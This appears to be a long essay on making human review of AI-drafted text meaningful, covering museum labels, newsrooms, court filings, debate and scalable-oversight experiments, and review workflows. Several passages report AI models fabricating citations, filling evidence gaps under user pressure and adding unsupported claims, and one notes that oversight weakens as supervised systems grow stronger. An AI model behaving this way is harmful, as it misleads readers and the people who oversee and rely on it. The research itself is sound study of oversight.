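In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can be blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to the automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and the people who built it.

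One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut, and they cut back the flow of cooling water. Much of the blame fell on them, although the designers had given them a misleading display. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Automation did most of the flying, but the pilots were still responsible when it failed.

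The digital editor at the invented museum is in a similar position. She did not choose the drafting tool or decide that it should write three hundred labels, and nobody gave her the paper file. Yet her name is next to the word "ready". If a visitor complained, the museum could truthfully say that an employee had reviewed the text. A newsroom can put a reporter in the same position. McClatchy, for example, wanted reporters' bylines on rewritten stories that it would publish with or without their agreement.

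The EU rule gives junior staff some protection. It places the labelling duty on the organisation and requires whoever holds editorial responsibility to have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. A museum therefore should not be able to comply by naming a junior editor, though her manager could still discipline her afterwards.

### A lawyer's signature

Sometimes it is fair to blame the person who signed. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in the law. State courts have their own rules against frivolous filings. A lawyer can't pass the responsibility on to a chatbot or a trainee.

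In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided in June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals enforced this duty after a breach. A woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the case. The court refused in an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that relied on two nonexistent cases. When she pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeals judges suspected that generative AI had produced them. They threw out the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most their rules allowed.

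Both the lawyer and the trial judge had the legal training and authority to reject the text, which meets the Article 26(2) standard of competence and authority. The usual separation of knowledge from authority therefore does not explain this error. Apparently neither looked up the two cases. The judge may have trusted the lawyer to have done so, just as the Sun-Times trusted its supplier. The wife's side exposed the invented cases, and it had a strong reason to look because the ruling against it relied on them, whereas a museum label has no opposing party to check it.

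The term "moral crumple zone" doesn't fit this lawyer well. Searching for a case by name takes a minute or two, so checking all 15 citations would have taken half an hour at most. The lawyer could decide whether to use AI and could have declined to file the brief. The judge also signed a text containing invented cases but paid no fine, which is harder to defend.

Fines have not stopped AI-invented material from appearing in court filings. By 2026, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than a thousand court decisions involving such material, many of them concerning people without a lawyer. Penalties may still have prevented some cases, but we can't tell how many, because far more people were using AI and we don't know how many checked their citations for fear of a fine.

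### When liability improves checking

Lijo's model of checking time helps distinguish liability that leads to proper checking from liability that only shifts blame. In the earlier example, where 10% of drafts are wrong, a checker who cared about all ten hours lost to a published error would spend about 12 minutes on each draft. A checker who personally bears only part of that loss will spend less time, and one who fears a severe penalty will spend more.

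| Cost to the checker of a published error | Time spent on each draft | Published texts with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | 10% |
| 10 hours | About 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 100 hours | About 24 minutes | 0.08% |

The change from the first row to the second is the best case for personal liability, because liability makes the checker care about harm that would otherwise fall on somebody else. The third row prevents more errors but takes more time than it saves. The institution spends another 12 minutes on every draft to avoid errors that would have lost it an average of four to five minutes per draft. The extra checking could still be worthwhile for libel or a dangerous disclosure, where the harm from an error is equivalent to far more than ten hours of lost time.

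All three rows are for a checker who can choose how long to spend. If the employer allows three minutes per draft, the checker finds about 45% of the errors, however severe the penalty. If the only evidence is in a paper file that the checker doesn't know exists, neither a penalty nor more time will help. A penalty in such cases can lead the checker to refuse to approve anything doubtful, but this is useful only if the institution respects the refusal and doesn't publish anyway under the checker's name.

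In 1989 the US Supreme Court held, in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, that judges could punish only the lawyer who had signed a filing, not the law firm. The Court reasoned that signing should impress on the lawyer a personal duty that nobody else can perform. The rule changed in 1993, and a firm is now normally jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. The firm also decides how many briefs a lawyer has to file in a week, which affects how much time the lawyer has to check citations.

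The same division of responsibility would suit a museum. The museum could fairly hold a curator responsible for a label she had time to check and could have refused to approve. But if the department head gave her three hundred labels on a Friday and published them all on Monday, the department head should answer for the ones she didn't have time to check.

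## Can a decision-maker without the knowledge judge well?

A department head who has to answer for a label may not know who painted the miniature. Suppose the department head is a ceramics specialist. The curator, back from leave, writes that the miniature is by Anne Harle, while the AI draft names Thomas and mentions the stippling typical of his workshop. The department head has to choose between them.

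### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues against some philosophers that a layperson can do more than trust experts blindly. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about human experts, and most of this evidence is weaker when one of the "experts" is a fluent AI draft.

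Novices can rarely assess an expert's argument directly, but they can watch how experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. A language model can produce a polished reply to almost any objection within seconds, so its having the last word is hardly evidence of expertise.

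An argument still helps if the department head can check it. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice can't tell whether it is true and "exoteric" if a novice can. The claim that the stippling is typical of Thomas's workshop is esoteric, but the claim that the signature reads "Anne Harle" is exoteric for anyone with a photograph of it. It may still take an expert to tell whether the signature is genuine.

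Agreement among experts adds weight only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the AI draft would name Thomas with a probability of 90% if he painted the miniature, and 60% if Anne did, because his name appears throughout the sale records. If the draft names Thomas, a department head who started with no preference should think it 60% likely that he was the painter (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.6). If a second model with the same error rates and independent evidence also named Thomas, this would rise to 69%. But if the second model relies on the same sale records and repeats the first one's answer 95% of the time, whoever the painter was, its agreement adds nothing, and ten such models would still leave the figure at 60%. If a curator who gets such questions right 95% of the time then named Anne, it would be about 93% likely that Anne was the painter, even after all the models had named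 Thomas.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting how many experts hold a view is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general. This objection has some merit, because a person who chose carefully whom to follow gives us some evidence that the leader is worth following. A second copy of a model agrees with the first without having made such a choice, so its agreement doesn't provide that evidence.

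Credentials are less useful for judging an AI model than for judging a human expert. The curator's post is evidence that people who know the field judged her competent in it, but a model's score on a general test is weak evidence that it knows about minor painters in Bristol. Financial interests also affect how far a source can be trusted. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI model has no financial stake in who painted the miniature, but the firm that sold the tool and the manager who chose it have a stake when they vouch for its accuracy.

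Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, and they hold up better than the other kinds. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Somebody who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if the novice has no idea how they make them.

Later evidence seldom shows whether a museum label is right. A conservator may open a frame only once in a century, for example. The museum could build a record of the model's accuracy by testing it on objects whose makers it has already established from evidence the model can't access. But that record would apply only to similar objects, and a supplier's update to the model could make it out of date overnight. A record of the curator's accuracy would probably stay valid longer, if the museum has kept one.

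*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices should stop trying to settle such disputes, because trying won't reliably give them better-justified beliefs. A department head who has to decide about the label can still avoid deciding who the painter was, by publishing the label without a name or leaving the attribution to the curator.

### The people who explained the algorithm

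Goldman ends by asking what kinds of intermediaries could make a novice's trust less blind. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes such intermediaries in the Dutch police. For 31 months the researchers followed the use of software that predicted where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes were likely. Data scientists in another building had developed it, and police managers decided where to send officers. The managers never really looked at the software's map and left that to intelligence officers, who until then had done low-status work searching police databases for colleagues.

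At first the intelligence officers gave the managers a long weekly list of all the predictions, which the managers found too unspecific to use. The officers then tried to learn why the software had marked one area and not another. The data scientists showed them which variables the software used, but said the calculations were too complex to show which ones had mattered for a particular prediction. They could probably have shown more, because the software used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method that gives each variable a weight.

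The officers had more success learning what the managers wanted, which was as little text as possible. They cut an average of 28 time slots to five and 56 locations to two. They deleted burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before, and added details such as outdated locks or the names of possible suspects. The managers liked this and gave them about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings. Burglaries at the station fell by 47% in a year, and the managers gave the software much of the credit, although the fall may have had other causes.

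In the end, the officers stopped relying on the predictions. They had a simple tool built to summarise past crimes. They combined its results with their own judgement and presented their advice on a single slide without sources. The managers usually followed this advice and never noticed that it no longer came from the algorithm. They still formally decided where the police went, but the intelligence officers had gained much of the real authority.

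The officers may well have given better advice than the software, which had predicted car break-ins in an area where, they said, cars were not allowed. Waardenburg and colleagues did not measure whose advice was more accurate. Managers who don't know whose advice they are following can't build a track record for anyone. If burglaries fall, they credit the software for the officers' work. The same could happen in the museum if the digital editor read the draft and the curator's comments and gave the department head a single recommendation. The department head would find it easy to use but couldn't tell whether it rested on the signature, the model's guess or the editor's.

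### Asking an unreliable assistant

AI researchers face a version of Goldman's problem when they ask how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. They call this problem scalable oversight. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed studying it through "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can without expert help, and experts then grade the result.

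Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a small early version of this experiment, using answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. One group answered exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other group answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story.

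| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Estimates for experts or people with unlimited time | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, and their methods required no knowledge of the subject. They asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story. They asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation, to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. They also asked for individual facts before asking the full question, so that a confident wrong answer would not influence them.

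The result is encouraging but rests on four people per task. The researchers had excluded the best performer from each group, who did so well unaided that they hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants, unlike a department head, also learned the right answer after every question. They became more confident as well as more accurate, but on the exam questions where the group's combined vote had the highest confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

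The 2022 model is out of date, and any current model would answer most of these questions without help. Researchers have since applied the design to harder tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses it with people who commission software from an AI system but can neither fully specify what they want nor check what they get. Their position is closer to that of someone ordering three hundred labels.

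### Hearing both sides

In debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two advocates argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between the answers. The method should favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can judge well without the relevant knowledge. They gave judges difficult questions about science fiction stories the judges were not allowed to read, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two advocates who had the full story argued for opposing answers and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The 19 participants took turns as advocates and judges, and 12 of them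 belonged to New York University's debate team.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions but had AI models argue the cases. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a test phase. They also ran the experiment with AI models as judges.

| Accuracy of the judge | No help | One adviser | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
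| Michael and colleagues, people as advocates and judges | About 50%, going by the judges' initial estimates | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advocates and human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advocates and AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of a model's arguments, AI judges became less accurate if they heard one adviser and more accurate if they heard two opposing advocates. A persuasive draft is therefore most dangerous when nobody argues against it, as is usually the case. The benefit of debate also seems to depend on the advocates' skill. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human advocates with GPT-4, they found no difference between one adviser and two advocates.

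An adviser who is wrong half the time is a harsh stand-in for a modern drafting tool. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised this use of a single adviser as a benchmark. It also mentions a team that tried a "double consultancy", in which the judge hears one adviser for each answer but the advisers don't respond to each other. This worked better than the other alternatives to debate that the team tested, so some of debate's benefit may come from hearing a case for each answer.

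### What newer experiments found

Fictional stories are useful to researchers because the judge has no prior opinion about them, but judges can already have opinions about real subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and those who heard a debate were more accurate than those who heard one adviser. The benefit was greatest for people who already held mainstream scientific views. Sceptics became less overconfident, but debate did less to improve how they revised their views.

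In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each participant either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single AI adviser. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among those who read a debate, and went from 51% to 49% among those who questioned the adviser.

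The study's conclusion that debate helps people while one adviser does not is fair within limits, but 58% is only a little better than a coin toss. Judging by the percentages, each group had fewer than a hundred people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Human judges had reached 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

The difference may have several causes. Khan and colleagues trained and selected their judges, while Carro and colleagues recruited theirs online and let each see only one debate. The most important reason may be that the advocates in the story experiments had a text the judge lacked and could show genuine passages from it, whereas the judge in the 2026 experiment had only the advocates' word. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work supports this explanation, since debate had not consistently helped AI judges when the advocates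 had no such private source.

Groups of judges did better. Accuracy reached 65% when Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of several people who had read the debate and gave more weight to the confident ones. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confidence was a useful but fallible signal, since a quarter of the people who were at least 85% sure after the debate were wrong.

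An institution might try to save the department head's time by using a second model as the judge, but the results are mixed. When the models were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (a drop that could be chance), and that of the small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72% to 48%. Newer models would probably start from higher scores but could lose accuracy in the same way, so an institution would have to test the model it plans to use.

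It is also unclear whether debate will keep working as the advocates improve. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that better advocates help the judge. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, and in all four, oversight succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. Debate was one of the four games and had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability.

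### From a story to a label

In all these debates, somebody had already given the judge two answers, one of which was right. The invented label gave only one, Thomas. The department head would not have held a debate about the painter, because nothing in the draft suggested that the name was in doubt. A museum could use a second model to generate objections to every draft, but without the paper file it could not produce the signature. It might generate a case for another Bristol painter, or an objection that the database gives only a surname. That last objection would be valuable because it could send somebody to the curator. Debate can bring out only what at least one of the advocates knows. Michael and colleagues found that 46% of the judges' errors in human debates occurred when the honest advocate had overlooked an important argument or passage.

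The experiments also have answer keys, which many decisions about a label lack. Two good curators could disagree about whether the label should begin with Anne Harle's career or with the officer's ship, and two good reporters could disagree about whether a summary of a council meeting should lead with the tax rise or the new library. No researcher could score the department head's choice as right or wrong. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants noticed that the more open to interpretation a question was, the more often the model invented things or relied on weak hints in the story.

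An opposing advocate might still help with what a draft emphasizes or leaves out. Even qualified reviewers often miss omissions, but an opponent who knows how a looted bronze reached the museum has a reason to mention it if the draft doesn't. The department head can then decide what to do about it, and may judge such questions as well as the curator or better, because knowing what visitors can follow in forty seconds is a separate skill.

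A single sentence often mixes questions of fact and taste. The draft said that Thomas Harle painted the miniature "for the sitter's wife to wear while her husband was at sea". Whether to tell visitors a love story is a matter of taste, and the department head may rightly think they would enjoy one. But it takes evidence to establish that the sitter had a wife and that she wore the miniature. Someone who likes the story can easily approve these factual claims along with it.

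### Checks that need no subject knowledge

In mathematics, someone who doesn't understand an argument can sometimes still confirm that it is valid. An author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, it is correct whatever the author's reputation or record, so the reader needs none of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. The reader still has to trust the program, but its core is small, and specialists can examine it once instead of examining every proof.

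Anybody can run a program that checks a proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm first that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. For example, a program would rightly accept a proof that every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist and the claim therefore has no exceptions. A reader who saw only that the program had accepted the proof might think somebody had discovered something about primes.

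Museums and newsrooms have weaker checks of this kind. Someone with no knowledge of the subject can check whether a quoted sentence is in the recording, whether a recommended book exists, whether the figures in a table add up, or whether a painter was alive in the year on the label. Such checks would have stopped the Sun-Times' reading list. They are also easy to automate, and a failed one is easy to explain to a decision-maker, who doesn't have to take anyone's word for it.

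But passing these checks proves much less than passing a proof checker does. An accurate quotation can still mislead if it leaves out what the speaker said next. The invented label would also have passed, since Thomas Harle was alive in about 1795, worked in Bristol and had the surname in the database.

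## Workflows that give the expert's finding force

The curator can prove that Anne Harle painted the miniature, but the label won't change unless the museum's procedure requires someone to act on her evidence. Five arrangements can help. An institution can have the person who did the original work check the AI version, give a named expert the right to block release, require managers to explain every override in writing, have a second expert settle disputes, and plant errors to test whether these safeguards work.

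### Advice and permission

A review is advisory if the decision-maker can ignore its result, and authorising if nobody can release the text until the reviewer agrees. The Washington Post's podcast testers gave advice, whereas the Cabinet Office's records officer has authorising power because nobody may delete files without that officer's permission. Institutions call both "review", so a policy that promises expert review should specify which kind.

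The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, offered its 2026 authors an advisory review by an AI tool that checked the rigour of their proofs. STOC did not show the results to the committee that chose the papers, so authors could use the good comments without the risk that a mistaken one would lead to rejection.

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) also separates advice from approval, in this case for scientific papers drafted with AI. AI reviewers may point out gaps and recommend changes, but only a human "manuscript owner" can approve the evidence, methods and release. The owner takes the paper through eight gates, each with conditions that stop the paper from advancing, such as a number without a source. The drafting model must mark every claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a gap. A log records the evidence and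 the owner's decisions, including any decision to overrule an AI reviewer.

Under these rules, the name "Thomas" would have needed a source. The museum's record gives only "Harle, Bristol", so the forename would have been at best an assumption that somebody had to accept before release, and an impatient department head could still have accepted it. The design gives the knowledge and the authority to the same person, so it protects the owner from the AI but does not protect a curator from a department head.

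Jha and colleagues tested how AI models behave under such rules, using a shortened version of their prompt. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, received four real papers and had to write about six topics, with a citation for each. None of the papers covered two of the topics. Without the rules, neither model marked any of the 90 gaps. GPT-4o mini filled them with uncited prose, while GPT-5.2 fabricated a quarter of its citations. With the rules, the models fabricated no citations and marked 88 of the 90 gaps. The study did not test how carefully people approve things or how long they take.

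In a further test, the user insisted that "the editor" would not accept gaps. GPT-4o mini then filled 26 of 36 gaps with citations from outside the approved set, a few of them invented. GPT-5.2 did so in 2 of 24 cases and otherwise responded with a request for suitable papers. Both models are well behind current ones, which may do this less often. An institution can avoid relying on the model by building publishing software that won't release a text until the curator has approved it.

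Workflows also need to protect approved text from later editing. When Jha and colleagues asked the models to make an approved paragraph "more polished and compelling", all 45 revisions written without the rules added an unsupported number or a superlative, or removed a hedge. With the rules, 28 of 45 did. These paragraphs were artificial, but an editor takes the same risk by having a model tighten a label after the curator has approved it.

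### The person who did the original work

The simplest arrangement is to send the AI version back to someone who already knows the material. A reporter checks the summary of her own story, or a curator checks a label drawn from his own catalogue entry. This addresses the most basic failure, in which nobody competent looks at the text, and it is quick. At Bergens Tidende, the check takes the reporter a couple of minutes at most.

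The evidence for it is reasonable but thin, consisting of one newsroom's estimates and Lijo's calculation that a checker who finds errors faster should leave fewer of them. The approach also failed at the Sacramento Bee, where the original reporters reviewed the Swalwell story and missed the faulty sentence.

An institution can evade the arrangement by sending the original author a notice and treating silence as consent, or by using the author's name without asking, as happened to the Plain Dealer reporter on her honeymoon. The institution should therefore hold the text until the author answers. The arrangement also gives the author no power to stop anything, and it can't help with three hundred objects that nobody has written about.

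### A right to block

Under the second arrangement, a named expert, or a named deputy when the expert is away, can stop a text by identifying a statement and explaining what is wrong with it. This right covers only facts, so the curator can't use it to change the tone, the length or the opening date. The arrangement addresses overrides like the one at the Post.

Publishers have good reason to fear such vetoes. News loses value by the hour, and delays become more likely when several people can cause them. If a text needs approval from five specialists and each is late one time in ten, 41% of texts will be held up by at least one of them. Setting a deadline helps, and so does blocking only the disputed statement. The museum could publish the miniature's label the same afternoon with "Harle" and no forename. A newspaper can cut a doubtful quotation, but if the quotation is the story, it should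 accept the delay. The Nelson-Atkins museum had needed its identification-only default just once, which suggests that people mostly settle their differences in time. However, this is only one museum, and exhibitions have longer deadlines than newspapers.

Experts may also block content for reasons other than accuracy. A curator might dislike AI, resent the digital team or favour a rival attribution, and if determined, she can dispute almost any sentence, for example by arguing that "about 1795" should be "1797". Requiring her to identify the statement she disputes and provide evidence stops the crudest abuses and makes her honest objections more persuasive.

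A curator's right to block a label is harder to define for omissions than for false statements. If she can block only false statements, she can't stop a label that leaves out how a looted bronze reached the museum. But every label leaves something out, so a right to block any omission would let her stop any label. A workable compromise might let her block false statements outright, but let a manager overrule, in writing, her objections to omissions.

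The easiest way around an expert's right to block text is to produce the text where that right doesn't apply, as Politico tried to do by building Report Builder outside the newsroom. A manager can also ask the expert to approve a tool once and then treat all its output as approved.

### A written reason for every override

The third arrangement lets a manager publish despite an expert's objection, but the manager has to write down the reason and sign it. The objection and the reason stay on file with the text. This suits institutions that won't give the expert a veto. The few minutes of writing are part of the purpose, because an override should take more effort than clicking "publish".

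Recording an objection has little effect unless someone reads it. In the case of the cancelled humanities grants, the acting head's written objection mattered only when a judge read it a year later. In an ordinary museum, the rule would have an effect only if the director regularly read the overrides and asked about them. Jha and colleagues suggest comparing reviewers' recommendations with owners' decisions over time to find reviewers who have become too lenient. A director could check managers in a similar way, by counting how many of the objections they overruled later turned out to be right.

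Managers can evade the rule with stock phrases such as "operational need", or by asking for objections over the phone. They can also press the expert to withdraw an objection, so that officially there is nothing to override. The log should therefore include withdrawn objections. The rule also makes giving in to a mistaken objection easier than overruling it, so more correct sentences will get changed.

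### A second expert and a deadline

When the curator and the department head can't agree, a second expert can decide within a fixed time, say five working days. This protects the museum from both a first expert who is wrong and a manager who won't listen. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* found errors in their own solutions only because the evaluators returned to them with the disputed answers.

In the earlier example, an expert checked 1,000 texts and reported 80 real errors and 45 false alarms. The museum acted on 90% of her objections and changed about 40 good texts as a result. Suppose instead that a second expert rules on every objection, is right 90% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to hers. The museum still corrects 72 errors but changes only four or five good texts. At 15 minutes per objection, the second review takes about 31 hours. Sending the second expert only the objections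 that the department head disputes would take far less time, but the museum would still act on any false alarm the department head accepted.

The rule must also cover what happens if the second expert doesn't answer in time. If the museum then publishes the text unchanged, a manager can get their way by sending it to the second expert late. Publishing without the disputed statement gives the manager a reason to send it promptly. A manager could also choose a second expert who is likely to agree, so the museum should draw up its list of experts before any dispute arises. It should not tell the second expert who holds which view, but it should make sure they see the evidence, because an expert with access only to the database might confirm that Thomas was the painter.

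### Planted errors

An institution can plant errors to find out how many its checkers miss, which its records can't show. Someone mixes drafts containing known mistakes with the ordinary ones, keeps a secret list of them, tracks them through the process, and removes them before release whether or not anyone has noticed the mistakes. If neither the checkers nor the department head knows which drafts are planted, the test measures separately how often the checkers find the mistakes and how often the head acts on their findings.

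Suppose the curator reports 14 of 20 planted errors and the department head acts on 12 of those. The detection rate is 70% and the action rate is 86%. If the curator also reported 40 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 57 in total, and she missed about 17. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, since the true detection rate could be from 48% to 85%. They also take five hours of her time, at 15 minutes each.

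The best evidence for planting errors is the experiment in which doctors missed two thirds of the planted errors and then mostly agreed that the AI's drafts were trustworthy. Without the planted errors, nobody would have had a reason to doubt their judgment. Planting also makes errors more frequent, which should help keep checkers alert.

Secret tests can damage trust, however. The International Conference on Machine Learning hid watermarks in papers to catch reviewers who fed them to an AI model against the rules. The watermarks did not test whether anyone could find errors. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a scathing essay on the episode, describes how the organisers flagged 800 reviews, checked every one by hand and rejected 500 papers connected with the offenders. A museum would do better to tell its staff that there are planted errors and to use the results to change workloads,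 not to punish anyone.

Managers who want a flattering result can plant easy errors, such as a date in the wrong century. Even an honest tester can plant only errors that someone already knows about, so to test whether a checker opens the paper files, the museum needs help from a curator who has read them.

### Can the named person explain the work?

None of these arrangements shows that the person whose name is on a text understands it. STOC is trying to test for that understanding at its 2027 conference. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

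The worry is realistic. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. A proof checker had certified some of the results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

STOC 2027 requires a 20- to 30-minute video for each paper, in which at least one author appears and explains the ideas and difficulties behind it. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and the organisation of the talk, but an author has to give it. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The *Call for Papers* also requires authors to post their papers publicly under their own names and to disclose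 substantial use of AI. It limits each author to five submissions, though the chair can grant exceptions to any of these rules.

The committee calls all this an experiment, and its decisions aren't due until 1 February 2027, so only the number of submissions is known. STOC's public list has 1,665, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years and the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee expected. The rules did not keep the number small, although it might have been larger without them. If every paper has a video of the required length, the videos total 555 to about 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee expects reviewers to watch them mainly when they suspect that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper.

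A recording is a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, sees a similar problem with written disclosures of AI use. He expects authors to word them carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once their careers depend on them. He quotes a group of theory faculty who want hiring departments to test candidates' understanding more thoroughly, for example in a "chalk talk" at the board. Listeners can interrupt a chalk talk with questions the speaker hasn't prepared for. The STOC rule could also punish a good mathematician who speaks badly, even though the committee says it still mainly evaluates the paper.

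Making the videos takes time too. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The STOC Video* spending half a week on a polished one for the 2026 conference, and thinks the effort was worthwhile because people keep watching public videos for years. The 2027 videos don't need polish, but they will stay private, so authors won't get that lasting audience.

A museum could use a much shorter version. For the label about Thomas Harle's stippling, someone could ask the digital editor, "How do we know it was Thomas?" If she answered honestly, she would say that the model wrote it, and the label would go to the curator. Asking her to explain the label would prove little, because she could talk about the stippling for two minutes with nothing but the draft in front of her. Asking checkers "How do we know?" about a few labels chosen at random would take minutes.

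### What checkers ask for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four things a person needs to oversee an AI system well: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over one's own actions (which an exhausted checker lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. The right to block gives a checker the power to intervene, and choosing the original author as checker supplies much of the knowledge. To learn about control and motivation, Faas and colleagues held workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer.

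Most workshop participants started regrading everything themselves. They soon found this inefficient, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. In the discussions afterwards, they asked for a clear description of their role, information about the AI's strengths and how it reached its marks, a task that seemed meaningful, and contact with colleagues or with the AI. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other graders. The workshops did not measure whether any of these ideas would help people find more errors.

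Some of the designs would suit a museum. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, so a curator could mark a wrong name and leave the rewriting to an editor. Two groups left out the accept button for individual answers because having one made them want to grade every answer. Leaving it out would save effort, but a museum that relies on human review to avoid an AI notice in the EU needs to show that somebody examined each label. All four groups wanted to focus on some of the answers, and one participant proposed starting "where they need me most", with the answers the AI was least confident about.

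### Two hundred labels and twenty hours

Suppose a museum drafts 200 labels a month with AI, and its curator has 20 hours to check them. At 15 minutes each, she can check 80. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- Twenty of the 200 drafts are wrong, with one error each.
- In 15 minutes the curator finds 80% of the errors in the labels she checks. The museum corrects 90% of those, so a check removes 72% of errors.
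- She raises no false alarms, and all 20 hours go into checking.
- Editors can rank the drafts by risk, and the 80 riskiest contain 15 of the 20 errors.
- Labels that she doesn't check go out unchanged, except in the last row, where the museum holds them back.
- In the third row, her chance of finding an error grows with time as in Lijo's model, so six minutes gives her a detection rate of 47%.

| What the museum does | Labels published | Wrong labels published, on average | Share wrong |
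|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 80 at random | 200 | 14.2 | 7.1% |
| Checks the 80 riskiest | 200 | 9.2 | 4.6% |
| Checks all 200 for six minutes each | 200 | 11.5 | 5.7% |
| Publishes only 80, chosen at random and checked | 80 | 2.2 | 2.8% |

Checking the riskiest labels works best among the options that publish everything, but only because the ranking is good. If the 80 "riskiest" labels contained just 8 errors, the museum would do no better than by choosing labels at random. This could happen if the museum ranked labels by the model's confidence, which may be highest where the sale records are most misleading. It is safer to use rules about the records, with an editor flagging incomplete names, disputed ownership, living people and any statement without a source. The miniature would be flagged because the painter's forename is missing.

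A random check shows how many errors there are, so the museum could combine it with a check of the riskiest labels. Suppose the curator checks the 60 riskiest labels, which contain 13 errors, and 20 chosen at random from the other 140. On average the museum then publishes 9.9 wrong labels, less than one more than if she had checked the 80 riskiest. After a year she will have checked 240 supposedly safe labels, and the museum will know whether such labels really are safe.

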